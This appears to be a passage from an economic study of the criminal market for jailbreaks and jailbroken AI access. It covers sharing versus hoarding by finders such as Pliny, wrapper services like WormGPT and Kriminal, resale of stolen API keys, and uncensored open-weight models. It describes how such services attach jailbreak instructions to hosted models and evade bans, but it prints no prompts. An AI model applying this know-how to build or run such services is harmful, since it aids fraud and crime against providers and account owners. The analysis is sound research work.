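The benefits in $R$ include an audience, a reputation that may lead to paid work and, for people like Pliny, the satisfaction of advancing a cause. Reputation goes mainly to whoever posts first, so anyone who suspects that others are close to the same discovery is under pressure to post quickly. If they wait, they could lose the credit to a rival, and their jailbreak could stop working once the rival's version is patched.

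Publishing a jailbreak also has practical benefits. Strangers test it, report which models it works on and may repair it after a patch. The finder can use what other people have posted. But nobody enforces this exchange, and anyone can copy without contributing. Even among people who posted jailbreaks in 2023, most did so only once. Free sharing survives because the finder loses almost nothing when another person copies a jailbreak, at least until the copying brings a patch closer, and because a few enthusiasts get enough out of sharing to keep posting.

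Some people share jailbreaks only within a closed group. Shen and colleagues found one family of jailbreak prompts, which they call "Anarchy", whose users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Economists would call this a club good, because the members share the work of finding jailbreaks and exclude everyone else.

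Such a club is hard to maintain. Shen and colleagues recorded 22 accounts sharing this family. If all 22 had been members from the start, and each had only a 1 in 2,400 chance per day of posting it elsewhere, it would leak after 109 days on average. A larger group has more testers and ideas, but it leaks sooner.

The secrecy also probably achieved little. People shared the Anarchy family for 159 days, and the earliest large family, which started on a public forum, for 276. These periods run from the first post to the last, so they don't show how long either family worked. But if OpenAI was leaving well-known jailbreaks unpatched for most of the year, keeping one secret would have given it little extra protection.

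Keeping a jailbreak secret is more useful when the provider patches quickly, so hoarding has probably become more common as defences have improved. This is difficult to check because researchers can't count unpublished jailbreaks. Gasmi and colleagues report that none of their 198 prompts scored above 47 out of 100 on their risk scale, and suggest that the most serious attacks stay in criminal forums or state programmes. They may be right, but their system read only public, English-language sources, so the result can't show what exists elsewhere. Public prompts could also score low because most of them don't work very well. Bounties usually require confidentiality, which may also keep good jailbreaks from becoming public.

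Pliny's behaviour in the summer of 2026 is the clearest example of somebody weighing the two options. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its release in June. Within days, the US government restricted the model. 0DIN attributes the restriction to Pliny's viral jailbreak, while Anthropic says it followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, since the company reviewed the evidence with the government. In July, Pliny announced another universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing the risk of model bans. Pliny didn't mention the Fable 5 episode but probably had it in mind.

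A patch removes only the jailbreak, but a ban removes the whole model, including for people who used it legitimately. The person who found the jailbreak bears only a tiny share of that loss, so a purely selfish finder would mostly ignore it. Pliny may have cared about the other users, or about being blamed by them. According to Anthropic's review of the Amazon report, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, which is some reason to think that a ban could be out of proportion to the danger.

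Announcing a jailbreak without releasing it also lets a finder keep part of the reputation without shortening the time the jailbreak works. This works much better for Pliny, who has a long record of public jailbreaks, than it would for a newcomer whom nobody has reason to believe. But outsiders can't confirm that a withheld jailbreak exists or is as general as its finder says. Pliny's decision is therefore weak evidence about what was withheld, though it is good evidence that a leading publisher saw a new reason for restraint. It would take many more cases to show that finders in general have changed their behaviour.

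### Reddit's ban

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its main forum for sharing jailbreaks. The technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that the forum had more than 229,000 users and got no warning. Reddit cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, but didn't explain how the forum had broken it. X's new terms, effective from 15 January 2026, prohibited jailbreaking and allowed the company to close the accounts of people who did it. Finders who publish for attention therefore faced a greater risk of losing their audience.

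The forum had grown about 17-fold since Shen and colleagues recorded 13,500 members in 2023, but most members only read. In the 2023 data, 183 accounts, or about 1.4% of members, had posted jailbreaks there. If that share stayed the same, the ban displaced roughly 3,100 people who had ever posted one, and far fewer who did so regularly.

PiunikaWeb reports that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gives no figures. Nobody seems to have published data on whether jailbreak sharing fell after the ban or just moved.

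The closest evidence is about forums for hate speech and conspiracy theories. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises several studies of Reddit's actions against them. After Reddit banned two hateful forums in 2015, many users left the site, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. When two other communities moved to their own websites, participation fell, but some of the content became more extreme. Two forums partly migrated to a rival site, Voat, where one rebuilt its old social connections much better than the other. Reddit has also sometimes "quarantined" forums instead of banning them, which substantially reduced the number of newcomers but hardly changed existing members' behaviour.

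Jailbreakers could well follow the same pattern, with casual readers dropping out and committed contributors regrouping elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because people joined the hateful forums largely for the company, while many readers of a jailbreak forum wanted a working jailbreak and could get one from any source. Deleting the forum's archive would also have done little by itself, since popular jailbreaks had usually spread to several other places and older ones were already losing their value.

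The ban's effect on the supply of new jailbreaks matters more, and it may have been mixed. Novices who relied on a large public forum would have found it harder to get a new jailbreak, which presumably stopped some of them. But providers also lost a convenient place to find new jailbreaks to patch. If the most active contributors did move to closed Discord servers, their jailbreaks would reach fewer people and probably last longer.

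## What do sellers of jailbroken access offer, and at what price?

Someone who sells a jailbreak as text might sell it only once, because the first buyer can repost or resell it. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 products that underground sellers offered in 2023. Two of them, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, seem to have been little more than jailbreak prompts, and each cost 10 tokens of a hacking forum's own currency. Eight of the other 12 were chatbots sold by monthly subscription.

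By 2024 the usual arrangement was what Ciancaglini and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, call "jailbreak-as-a-service" in *Back to the Hype*. They found that sellers typically offered an anonymous connection to a legitimate model, a promise of privacy, and a jailbreak that they guaranteed and kept up to date.

Someone who buys the text of a jailbreak loses their money when the model's provider patches it, whereas a subscriber to a jailbroken service can stop paying. Monthly billing therefore moves most of the risk of a patch to the seller, who has a reason to repair the jailbreak quickly. A service also appeals to offenders who worry that the provider could trace them through their own accounts, although they have to trust an anonymous seller not to keep records.

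Selling access also largely avoids Arrow's information paradox, because a customer can try the chatbot without seeing the jailbreak. Three of the 14 sellers in 2023 offered free samples. Free trials were still common in 2026. The chatbot MessiahGPT, for example, came with 50 free queries.

Hiding the jailbreak doesn't work very well. Lin and colleagues recovered the instructions from 54 of the 55 free chatbots they studied that concealed them. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, did the same with a paid service. Its operator added protections within days, and he recovered the new instructions too. A skilled customer could presumably copy the instructions and cancel. Those who stay are probably paying more for working accounts, repairs and convenience than for the hidden instructions.

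### The parts of a wrapper service

A wrapper service runs on somebody else's model. The operator usually opens an account with a provider, or with an intermediary that offers many models, and pays for what customers use. Ciancaglini and Sancho explain in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that few criminals build their own model because training a competitive one takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and expertise, and legitimate companies have already spent billions of dollars on it.

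The operator then adds instructions that include a jailbreak, which may cost nothing to find. The instructions that Lin and colleagues recovered from one paid service, EscapeGPT, closely resembled a jailbreak that was already public. But some operators seem to want specialist help. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 more people on criminal forums have been offering to hire or partner with AI specialists. Recruiters who had looked for programmers and fraudsters were advertising for prompt engineers.

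Some operators also train the model further, though not necessarily to make it better at crime. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo examined Xanthorox, the supposedly independent chatbot that relied on jailbroken commercial models, including Google's. As far as they could tell, the extra training only removed refusals and gave the chatbot a flirtatious personality. The product could therefore be only about as good as the underlying Google model, minus any accuracy lost to the jailbreak.

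In 2023, sellers had little need to build their own storefront, because platforms such as Poe let anyone combine a commercial model with their own instructions and publish the result as a chatbot. One seller's demonstration stayed on Poe from July 2023 until at least March 2024, even though it broke the platform's rules. Other sellers used ordinary web-shop services that accept cryptocurrency, or delivered the chatbot through the messaging app Telegram.

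Payment and support can still take some human work. Researchers at the security company SOCRadar bought access to one service for *WormGPT* (2026). A bot opened the conversation, but a person with limited English eventually sent the payment details, and the chatbot was working about an hour later. Xanthorox's seller promised round-the-clock support and direct contact with the developer to customers who paid $2,500 a year.

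Operators also have to restrain their customers, even when they advertise a chatbot without limits. Xanthorox's seller threatened to close the accounts of people who used it to make phishing sites, and the button for internet access never worked. Sancho and colleagues suggest that he was trying to avoid attracting Google's attention. All of a wrapper's customers depend on the operator's access to the model, so one reckless customer can end the service for everybody. The customers with the riskiest requests may be willing to pay the most, but they are also the most likely to get the operator's access cut off.

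If $n$ customers each pay $P$ a month and send $m$ messages, an operator's monthly profit is

$$n(P - mg) - L$$

where $g$ is the cost of each message, including failed attempts and replaced accounts, and $L$ is the monthly cost of repairs, support and the storefront. Suppose $L$ is $2,000, each customer sends 200 messages and each message costs 2 cents. At $50 a month, the operator needs 44 customers to break even. At $8 a month, the operator needs 500. If bans raise the cost per message to 4 cents, the $50 service needs only four more customers, but the $8 service can no longer make any money. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that very cheap services depend on customers who send few messages, or on model access that somebody else pays for.

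### The market in 2023

Lin and colleagues were the first to study this market systematically. They collected 13,353 listings related to language models from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised a malicious chatbot or similar tool, and one vendor posted 11 of them. The first of the 25 appeared in April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August.

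Of the study's often-cited total of 212 services, 198 were free chatbots on Poe and a similar platform, FlowGPT. The researchers searched the platforms for relevant keywords, used an automated tool to flag text that was unsuitable for work, and kept each chatbot that gave at least one usable malicious answer in three tries. On FlowGPT, the chatbots they kept averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ones that weren't malicious. Sexual role-play could account for much of this use, since a chatbot that passes both tests might also be good at it, but Lin and colleagues treat the higher average as a sign of alarming misuse.

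Eight models powered the products and chatbots whose workings the researchers could identify. Four came from OpenAI, two came from Anthropic, and two were open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots.

Lin and colleagues found prices from $5 to $199 a month, and one seller also offered 50 messages for 78 cents. Sellers undercut one another. EscapeGPT's seller, for example, advertised a much lower price than WormGPT's and claimed better performance. Lin and colleagues also compared the top price of $199 with the $399 charged for a conventional piece of malware on an underground forum. That comparison makes the chatbots look cheaper than they were, because the $399 bought a finished program. Two months of the most expensive chatbot cost almost as much, and the customer still had to produce something with it.

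Lin and colleagues report that services based on jailbreaks, such as CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were often cheaper than those based on retrained models, such as WormGPT and FreedomGPT. The evidence for this pattern is thin. They couldn't determine what the most expensive service, BLACKHATGPT, was based on. Its seller presented it as a new model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho later found that it just sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's model. EscapeGPT's seller openly described a jailbreak and charged $64.98, about a third of BLACKHATGPT's price. Two cases can't establish a rule, but what buyers believed about a product may have affected its price more than what it cost to make.

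### What WormGPT earned

WormGPT was the best-known product of 2023. Its developer released it that June and said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model, with extra training on material about malware. It was therefore not a wrapper around a hosted model, but its developer sold it to the same customers who bought wrappers, and it is the only one of these services with a documented income.

Bitcoin and Ethereum payments are public, so anyone who knows a seller's address can add up what it received. Lin and colleagues identified one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the Bitcoin address received 27 payments worth $26,783 and the Ethereum address received 57 worth $1,542. The total, $28,325, is about $16,000 a month.

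Lin and colleagues say they checked the amounts against WormGPT's prices. The average Bitcoin payment, $992, is plausible for a mix of annual subscriptions at €550 and private installations at about €5,000. But the average Ethereum payment was only $27, and the lowest monthly price Simonovich reports is €60. The 57 Ethereum payments add up to less than half of what 57 monthly subscriptions would cost at that price, so many of them must have been something else, such as test transfers or part payments.

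WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security (2023) that about 200 customers had paid by early August. That is more than twice the number of traced payments, some of which came later. He may have exaggerated. Earlier customers may also have paid in other ways, in which case the true revenue was higher than $28,325. The traced payments continued for five weeks after WormGPT announced its closure on 8 August, so some buyers may have received nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for access and never got it.

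The traced sum is modest, though it may be only part of the total. The developer said he had done 30% to 35% of the work, and a third of the traced revenue would have been about $5,300 a month before costs. Anthropic now offers more for a single universal jailbreak than both addresses received in eight weeks. Most of WormGPT's competitors had far less publicity and probably earned less. The developer also lost his anonymity when Krebs on Security named him on the day the service closed.

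### Kriminal: reselling Grok by subscription

By August 2026, a service called Kriminal had a public website with a login button, a cryptocurrency checkout and five tiers, one of them free. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the website's code contained the names of its suppliers and links to the pages where the operators topped up their accounts, although the seller told potential customers that the service was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

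Kriminal's main supplier was xAI, whose Grok models handled all ordinary conversations. An intermediary provided models from Mistral and Meta for specialised tasks. The service also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, although ThreatDown couldn't tell how the operators had obtained it. Other companies supplied web search, hosting and payments. The operators themselves contributed mostly the storefront and a block of added instructions.

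Customers could pay 10 cents per Grok message or subscribe. ThreatDown lists each tier's price and approximate monthly allowance. From these we can calculate the price per message and how many messages a subscriber must send before subscribing is cheaper than paying per message.

| Paid tier | Monthly price | Messages included | Price per message | Messages needed to beat 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
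| Agent | $12.99 | about 200 | 6.5 cents | 130 |
| Operative | $34.99 | about 600 | 5.8 cents | 350 |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | about 1,200 | 5.0 cents | 600 |
| Ghost | $99 | about 1,800 | 5.5 cents | 991 |

The most expensive tier costs more per message than the one below it, perhaps because it includes four specialised agents for tasks such as exploit research. Subscribers who use less than about half of their allowance would spend less if they paid per message, and the service earns most from those who rarely use it.

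For a novice, these prices are low compared with the cost of finding and using a jailbreak without help. In the earlier example, a novice with a copied jailbreak spent $40 worth of time on each success. If one Kriminal message in a hundred gave a useful answer, each success would cost $10 at the pay-as-you-go price, plus the time spent sending the messages. An expert who could get the same answer for about $1 would have no reason to subscribe, except perhaps for anonymity.

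Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these numbers, but they work out to only about eight messages per user, so either the service was very new or most of the people who tried it soon lost interest. At 10 cents each, the messages would have brought in $1,840 in total. Subscriptions could have brought in more, since subscribers also pay for messages they don't send. But if 5% of the users had the cheapest paid subscription and the rest paid nothing, monthly revenue would have been only about $1,500.

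ThreatDown argues that having so many suppliers makes Kriminal resilient, because each company sees only part of the operation. This seems partly right. A payment company can't tell what a customer asked the model, and Kriminal could easily replace its search supplier. But xAI receives the conversations and could cut off the main product by closing one account. Kriminal's resilience would then depend on how quickly its operators could open another account or move their customers to a different model.

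### From free tutorial to product

Sellers can also use free jailbreaks as advertising. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking offender who uses the name Trim. On 13 March 2026, Trim joined a cybercrime forum and posted a detailed guide to jailbreaking Claude. He wrote that he was new and wanted to earn trust by offering something useful. The post also helped him test his methods, because another member replied with technical details that confirmed them.

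On 21 June, Trim returned with a product that scans websites for security flaws. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and another model with 14 conventional scanning tools, and he said it could produce a finished report in under ten minutes. The product came 100 days after the guide by Maor's dating, or 82 days if the guide dates from 31 March, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports.

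By publishing, Trim gave up some of the jailbreaks' useful life in return for a reputation he could later use to attract customers. This strategy works best for somebody who plans to sell more than the jailbreak. A customer who copied the guide would still need the scanning tools and the accounts, and would have to connect them. Customers of this product get a report about a particular website and never need to talk to a model, so the jailbreak is one of many components. That probably makes the product harder to copy than a chatbot with added instructions.

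Maor describes the product as commercially deployed, but it is not clear that Trim had sold anything. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money from it. Maor gives no price. The case is good evidence of how quickly someone can turn a jailbreak into a product, but little evidence of whether the product was profitable.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

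No one publishes a regular price index for these services, so the table below combines the 2023 prices with later ones from research on particular sellers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded the prices of WormGPT 4, one of several later products to use the WormGPT name. The prices of MessiahGPT and APEX AI, which its seller advertised as a tool for planning whole attacks, come from research by the security company Trellix. Antipov (2026), in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, reported these two products' prices for a Russian security news site.

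| Service | Date | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | April 2023 | 10 forum tokens | Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT (original) | mid-2023 | €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year, about €5,000 for a private installation | Simonovich |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | €90 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| WolfGPT | July 2023 | $150 once | Lin and colleagues |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | $10 once | Lin and colleagues |
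| EscapeGPT | August 2023 | $64.98 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| BadGPT | August 2023 | $120 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| BLACKHATGPT | August 2023 | $199 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for an advanced package | Sancho and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4 | from September 2025 | $50 a month, $110 for three months, $175 a year, $220 once | Unit 42 |
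| MessiahGPT | first half of 2026 | from $8 a month after 50 free queries | Antipov |
| APEX AI | first half of 2026 | $100 a month for one version | Antipov |
| Kriminal | August 2026 | free to $99 a month | ThreatDown |

The cheapest monthly subscription in the 2023 study cost $64.98, but by 2026 a customer could start at $8 or $12.99. Xanthorox cost 50% more than the most expensive service of 2023. This suggests that the price range widened, but the sample is too small and the products too different to draw a firm conclusion about the average. The security company Rapid7 also warns in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) that prices are highly volatile and only indicative. It says the cheapest subscriptions cost very little, while professional-grade systems can cost thousands of dollars.

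Free products limit what the cheaper sellers can charge. KawaiiGPT, a free product that appeared in July 2025, does much the same as WormGPT 4, and its creator claimed more than 500 registered users. It also relied on commercial models, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho. A seller charging $50 a month has to persuade customers that the paid product is more reliable or more private, which they can't easily check before buying.

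### How long do the sellers last?

Trend Micro and Rapid7 differ on how stable the market is. At the end of 2025, Trend Micro's Ciancaglini and Sancho thought it had begun to consolidate around a handful of established sellers, after a period in which new brands appeared every week. Six months later, Rapid7 described a volatile market of short-lived services, rebranded products and scams. It called most of the names "disposable marketing shells" that help sellers escape a takedown or recover from a failed product.

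Both could be right if many sellers enter and a few survive. SecurityBrief UK, summarising Trend Micro's findings, reports that many offers disappear quickly and that those that last tend to rely on mainstream models. Xanthorox may be one of the survivors, since its seller first announced it in October 2024 and Rapid7 was still showing its prices in June 2026. But neither Trend Micro nor Rapid7 published monthly counts of services opening and closing, which would settle the matter. Both companies also sell security products, so they have some reason to present the market as a growing threat.

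Of the nine services from 2023 that Lin and colleagues had obtained, only four still worked in March 2024. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the two older models they used, apparently as part of its normal product changes rather than in response to crime. The other two no longer had websites. Yet 24 of the 25 original advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements would have made the market look much healthier than it was.

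A name can also outlast its product by years, so an old name is poor evidence that the business behind it has lasted. Eight of the 14 names from 2023 appear again in Rapid7's survey of the 2026 market, but the original products behind at least six of those eight had stopped working or closed by March 2024.

WormGPT 4's prices give a hint of how long its seller expected customers to stay. A year cost only 3.5 times as much as a month. Let $s$ be the chance that somebody who is using the service one month will still want it, and still be able to use it, the next. The annual price is then a fair exchange for paying monthly if

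$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{11} = 3.5$$

This gives $s$ of about 0.72, or a 28% chance each month that the customer leaves or the service fails. The same calculation gives about 30% for the three-month price and 23% for the one-off price. These are not real estimates of survival, because sellers also discount long subscriptions for other reasons, such as needing cash, and the one-off price included the source code. But the seller evidently preferred $220 at once to the prospect of $50 a month. Xanthorox's annual package cost 8.3 times its monthly price, which implies a monthly chance of loss of only about 7%. That package included extra features, but the smaller discount fits Trend Micro's view that a few sellers expect to stay in business.

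### What is the WormGPT name worth?

A brand normally helps buyers because its owner would lose future sales by putting the name on a bad product. This works only if the owner can stop others from using the name. A criminal seller can't realistically sue for trademark infringement, and WormGPT's developer had publicly abandoned the project, so after August 2023 anyone could sell a product under the WormGPT name.

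Many sellers took the name WormGPT, which Rapid7 compares to a generic trademark for unrestricted AI. Simonovich examined two services advertised as WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025. One used a model from Mistral and the other was a wrapper around Grok. Neither had any apparent connection with the original, which had run on GPT-J. The first of the two services had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, while WormGPT 4's had 571. SOCRadar also found two public websites selling subscriptions as WormGPT without any verifiable link to the name's first owner.

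A new seller who uses the name doesn't have to make it known. SOCRadar says more than a hundred outlets covered the original, and people who remember those reports may search for the name. Bad publicity can therefore help later sellers even if it drives the first owner out of business. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* makes a similar point about Xanthorox, whose mystique came partly from advertising stunts and alarmed descriptions in security companies' blogs.

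The WormGPT name doesn't seem to let sellers charge more. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month, less than the original, while Xanthorox's seller asked six times as much under a new name. We would expect this if buyers know that anyone can call a product WormGPT, because they can then infer from the name what kind of product it is, but not who made it or whether it works.

Ciancaglini and Sancho found a website using the WormGPT name to seek investment in a "next-generation unconstrained LLM" and claiming to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. They doubt the figure, which would be over 100 times the revenue that Lin and colleagues traced to the original WormGPT. If even a small part of it is true, sellers using the name may make more from investors than from criminals who want a chatbot.

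## Why do offenders also buy stolen accounts or run open models?

Cheap access to a hosted model makes a jailbreak for it more valuable, but a good open-weight model makes the jailbreak less valuable because offenders can use that model instead. Offenders can now get both easily, so demand for jailbreaks depends on more than how well providers defend their models.

### The price of someone else's account

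Google's analysts found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report of 26 September. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so a 97% discount would cut the price to $6. Many sellers charge more. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes discounts of 70% to 90%. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* found a seller renting out shares of ChatGPT Plus accounts for $6.99 a month or $34.99 a year, about 65% to 85% below the usual $20 a month.

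Other sellers pool many stolen keys behind one gateway, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer". Sugue reports that one such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited access to advanced models and left one company with almost $1 million in costs. Okta also mentions an organisation billed nearly $1 million, which may be the same case.

The thieves earn far less than the amounts on these bills. At 97% off, $1 million of use brings in $30,000, and at 70% off, $300,000. Customers with unlimited access presumably also use the models for things they would never have paid full price for. Still, the business seems attractive. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google expects criminals to favour it over cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Some groups already specialise in breaking in and others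 in reselling the access.

The supply of stolen logins is probably large. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyzes data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data included many login tokens that thieves could try to use to enter AI accounts, and somebody had released the whole dataset on a Telegram channel.

Thieves often use up a stolen key quickly. In one of Google's cases, they made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which must have been automated. According to Unit 42, many providers don't limit how much an account can use and send the bill later, so the owner may notice the theft only after the damage is done. A thief who expects to lose the key soon and doesn't pay for its use has little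 reason to use it sparingly. A patient thief might do better by keeping usage within the normal range. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, points out that companies new to AI expect their usage to jump, which makes a thief easier to miss.

### What a discount does to the cost of jailbreaking

In the earlier cost model, stolen access lowers the price of replacement accounts and the cost of using the model in each attempt. The saving is small for somebody chatting with a model, because the value of their own time makes up most of the cost of an attempt. It can be much larger when the model works as an agent on a long task.

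Suppose an agent uses $20 worth of a model on each attempt, and one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards and finishes the job. Each success costs $200 at the normal price but only $6 at 97% off. If better safeguards cut the success rate to one in a hundred, the discounted customer pays $60 per success, still much less than the full-price customer paid before. For the model bill alone, a 97% discount cancels out a 33-fold fall in the success rate. A product like Trim's website scanner, which relies on Claude, would therefore benefit more from cheap access than a simple chatbot would.

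Hultquist argues that this gives attackers an economic advantage, because the companies they attack need the same AI tools for defence but pay far more for them. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a recent large-scale example, a ten-day campaign in which victims paid most of the cost.

### Insurance against bans

Because AI companies watch for misuse, some sellers offer "guaranteed access". If the company bans a stolen account, the real owner loses it too, but the seller gives the customer a new login at no extra charge. This insures the customer against bans, apart from the inconvenience of switching accounts. The seller pays for the replacement, which costs little while stolen logins are plentiful.

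Sellers who offer free replacements face the same problems as insurers. Their customers have less reason to be careful, and the guarantee appeals most to those most likely to need it. The seller in eSentire's example limited this risk by offering only a one-month warranty, even to customers who paid for a year.

Stolen access also hides the customer's identity from the provider, which might call the police, because the account is in the victim's name. But the customer may be much more visible to the seller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service whose operator can see every customer's prompts. An operator with that access might blackmail customers or steal their ideas.

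Most stolen logins leave the safeguards in place, so cheaper access through them should increase the demand for jailbreaks. However, Rapid7 notes that hijacked keys may give access to more capable models and avoid restrictions tied to the offender's own identity. Some business customers also have permission to loosen a provider's filters for legitimate work. A thief who got into such an account would need less of a jailbreak, or possibly none.

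### Customers who may not want a jailbreak

The trade in cheap access is a poor measure of that demand, because many customers may only want to save money. Unit 42 attributes the growth of "transfer stations", which resell access at a fraction of the retail price, to regional restrictions and the high cost of the best models. A programmer in a country where Claude isn't available might use one for ordinary work. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that thieves' motives ranged from free personal use to selling access to people banned by a provider or in sanctioned countries.

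Some of this access comes from fake sign-ups, which Okta distinguishes from account takeovers. Poison Claude's advertisements attributed its low prices to free introductory credits, such as $100 from a cloud company. The company that offers the credit then bears the cost, rather than a customer. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* calls this a grey market, a term that seems to fit the customers better than the sellers.

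### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 describes in unusual detail how people sold stolen access together with a way around the safeguards, though its claims are allegations, not a court's findings. The case concerns OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, which Microsoft offered through its cloud service, but the business worked much like one built on a language model. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and in February 2025 named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

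According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images. The complaint alleges that a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of them, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members collecting credentials that customers had left exposed in public.

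Microsoft divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. Providers often offered several tiers of service and payment. The tools were simple enough for people who couldn't write their own code, and users also got detailed instructions for producing forbidden content. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

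Of the seven users listed in the complaint, Microsoft accuses four of making such images. The other three didn't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Seven people are too few to support an estimate, but some users of a service designed to get around safeguards apparently wanted only the free or cheap access.

It is hard to tell how large the business was. One email to Microsoft's lawyers alleged that a proxy service had more than 3,500 users and that its operators might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of access. Microsoft suspected that several of the people writing to its lawyers were members of the group trying to blame one another, so there is little reason to trust the email's figures. In its complaint, Microsoft alleged only a loss of more than $5,000, the legal minimum for one of its claims.

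A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft could detect the operation because the requests went through its servers. When offenders run an open-weight model, no provider can detect them this way.

### Luciferus, a service no provider can patch

In August 2026 the security company Sophos found a forum advertisement for Luciferus, a chatbot sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claimed it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service is based on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

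*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the forum advertisement listed monthly prices of $35, $55 and $75, while the service's own website listed $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos noted the discrepancy but had no explanation. The website's prices are about 37% lower for all three tiers, which suggests a discount for buying directly, or perhaps a currency conversion, rather than careless advertising. The forum seller also offered to set up a private model trained on the customer's own data, at a negotiated price.

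A seller has several reasons to prefer an open model. Nobody outside the business can patch it, so the seller has no jailbreak to repair and the product can last longer. The seller also has no provider account to lose, so one reckless customer can't get everyone cut off. Because the seller pays for computers rather than for each message, heavy users reduce profits less if the machines would otherwise be idle. A web host or payment company could still drop the business, but the seller would keep the model and could set it up elsewhere.

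The disadvantage for the seller is that competitors and customers can download the same model. *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported in August that after Alibaba released Qwen 3.8, people quickly posted versions without safeguards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Sellers also compete with a company that sells such a product publicly and lowered its entry price in October, as described in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026).

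An expert quoted by The Record said there were hundreds of uncensored models on the dark web, including several built around popular ones such as DeepSeek. That number is hard to check, and many of the products could be the same few models under different names. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the leaked source code of one service contained an open model from the French company Mistral. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

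Buyers have so many alternatives that a seller can't charge much extra for a product that no provider can patch. Luciferus costs about as much as WormGPT 4, at $50 a month, or the middle tiers of Kriminal, which resells Grok. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* warns that the lack of restrictions lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. This is probably true for people who couldn't install a model themselves, but Luciferus mostly saves everyone else the trouble of installing and hosting one.

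### Why people still jailbreak closed models

Open models are free and nobody can ban their users, but some offenders still jailbreak closed ones, partly because the more capable open models are hard to run at home. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory just to hold the parameters, which is more than most home computers can use to run a model at a useful speed. Smaller models run on cheaper machines but are usually less capable. An offender can rent a large computer, but that costs money and creates another account that somebody could trace.

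Hosting also has fixed costs, so it suits a seller with many customers better than a person with occasional requests. This fits Rapid7's description of the market in June 2026. Offenders at the cheap end often used free tools or stolen access to mainstream services, while some expensive services claimed to host their own models.

Stolen access makes closed models even more competitive. The $60 gateway that Google described cost less than the top tier of Luciferus on the forum, and its customers got better models without special hardware. Some criminal and state-backed groups avoid hardware costs by breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own models there. No AI provider can patch or monitor those models, but the company that owns the server might notice the extra load and remove the models.

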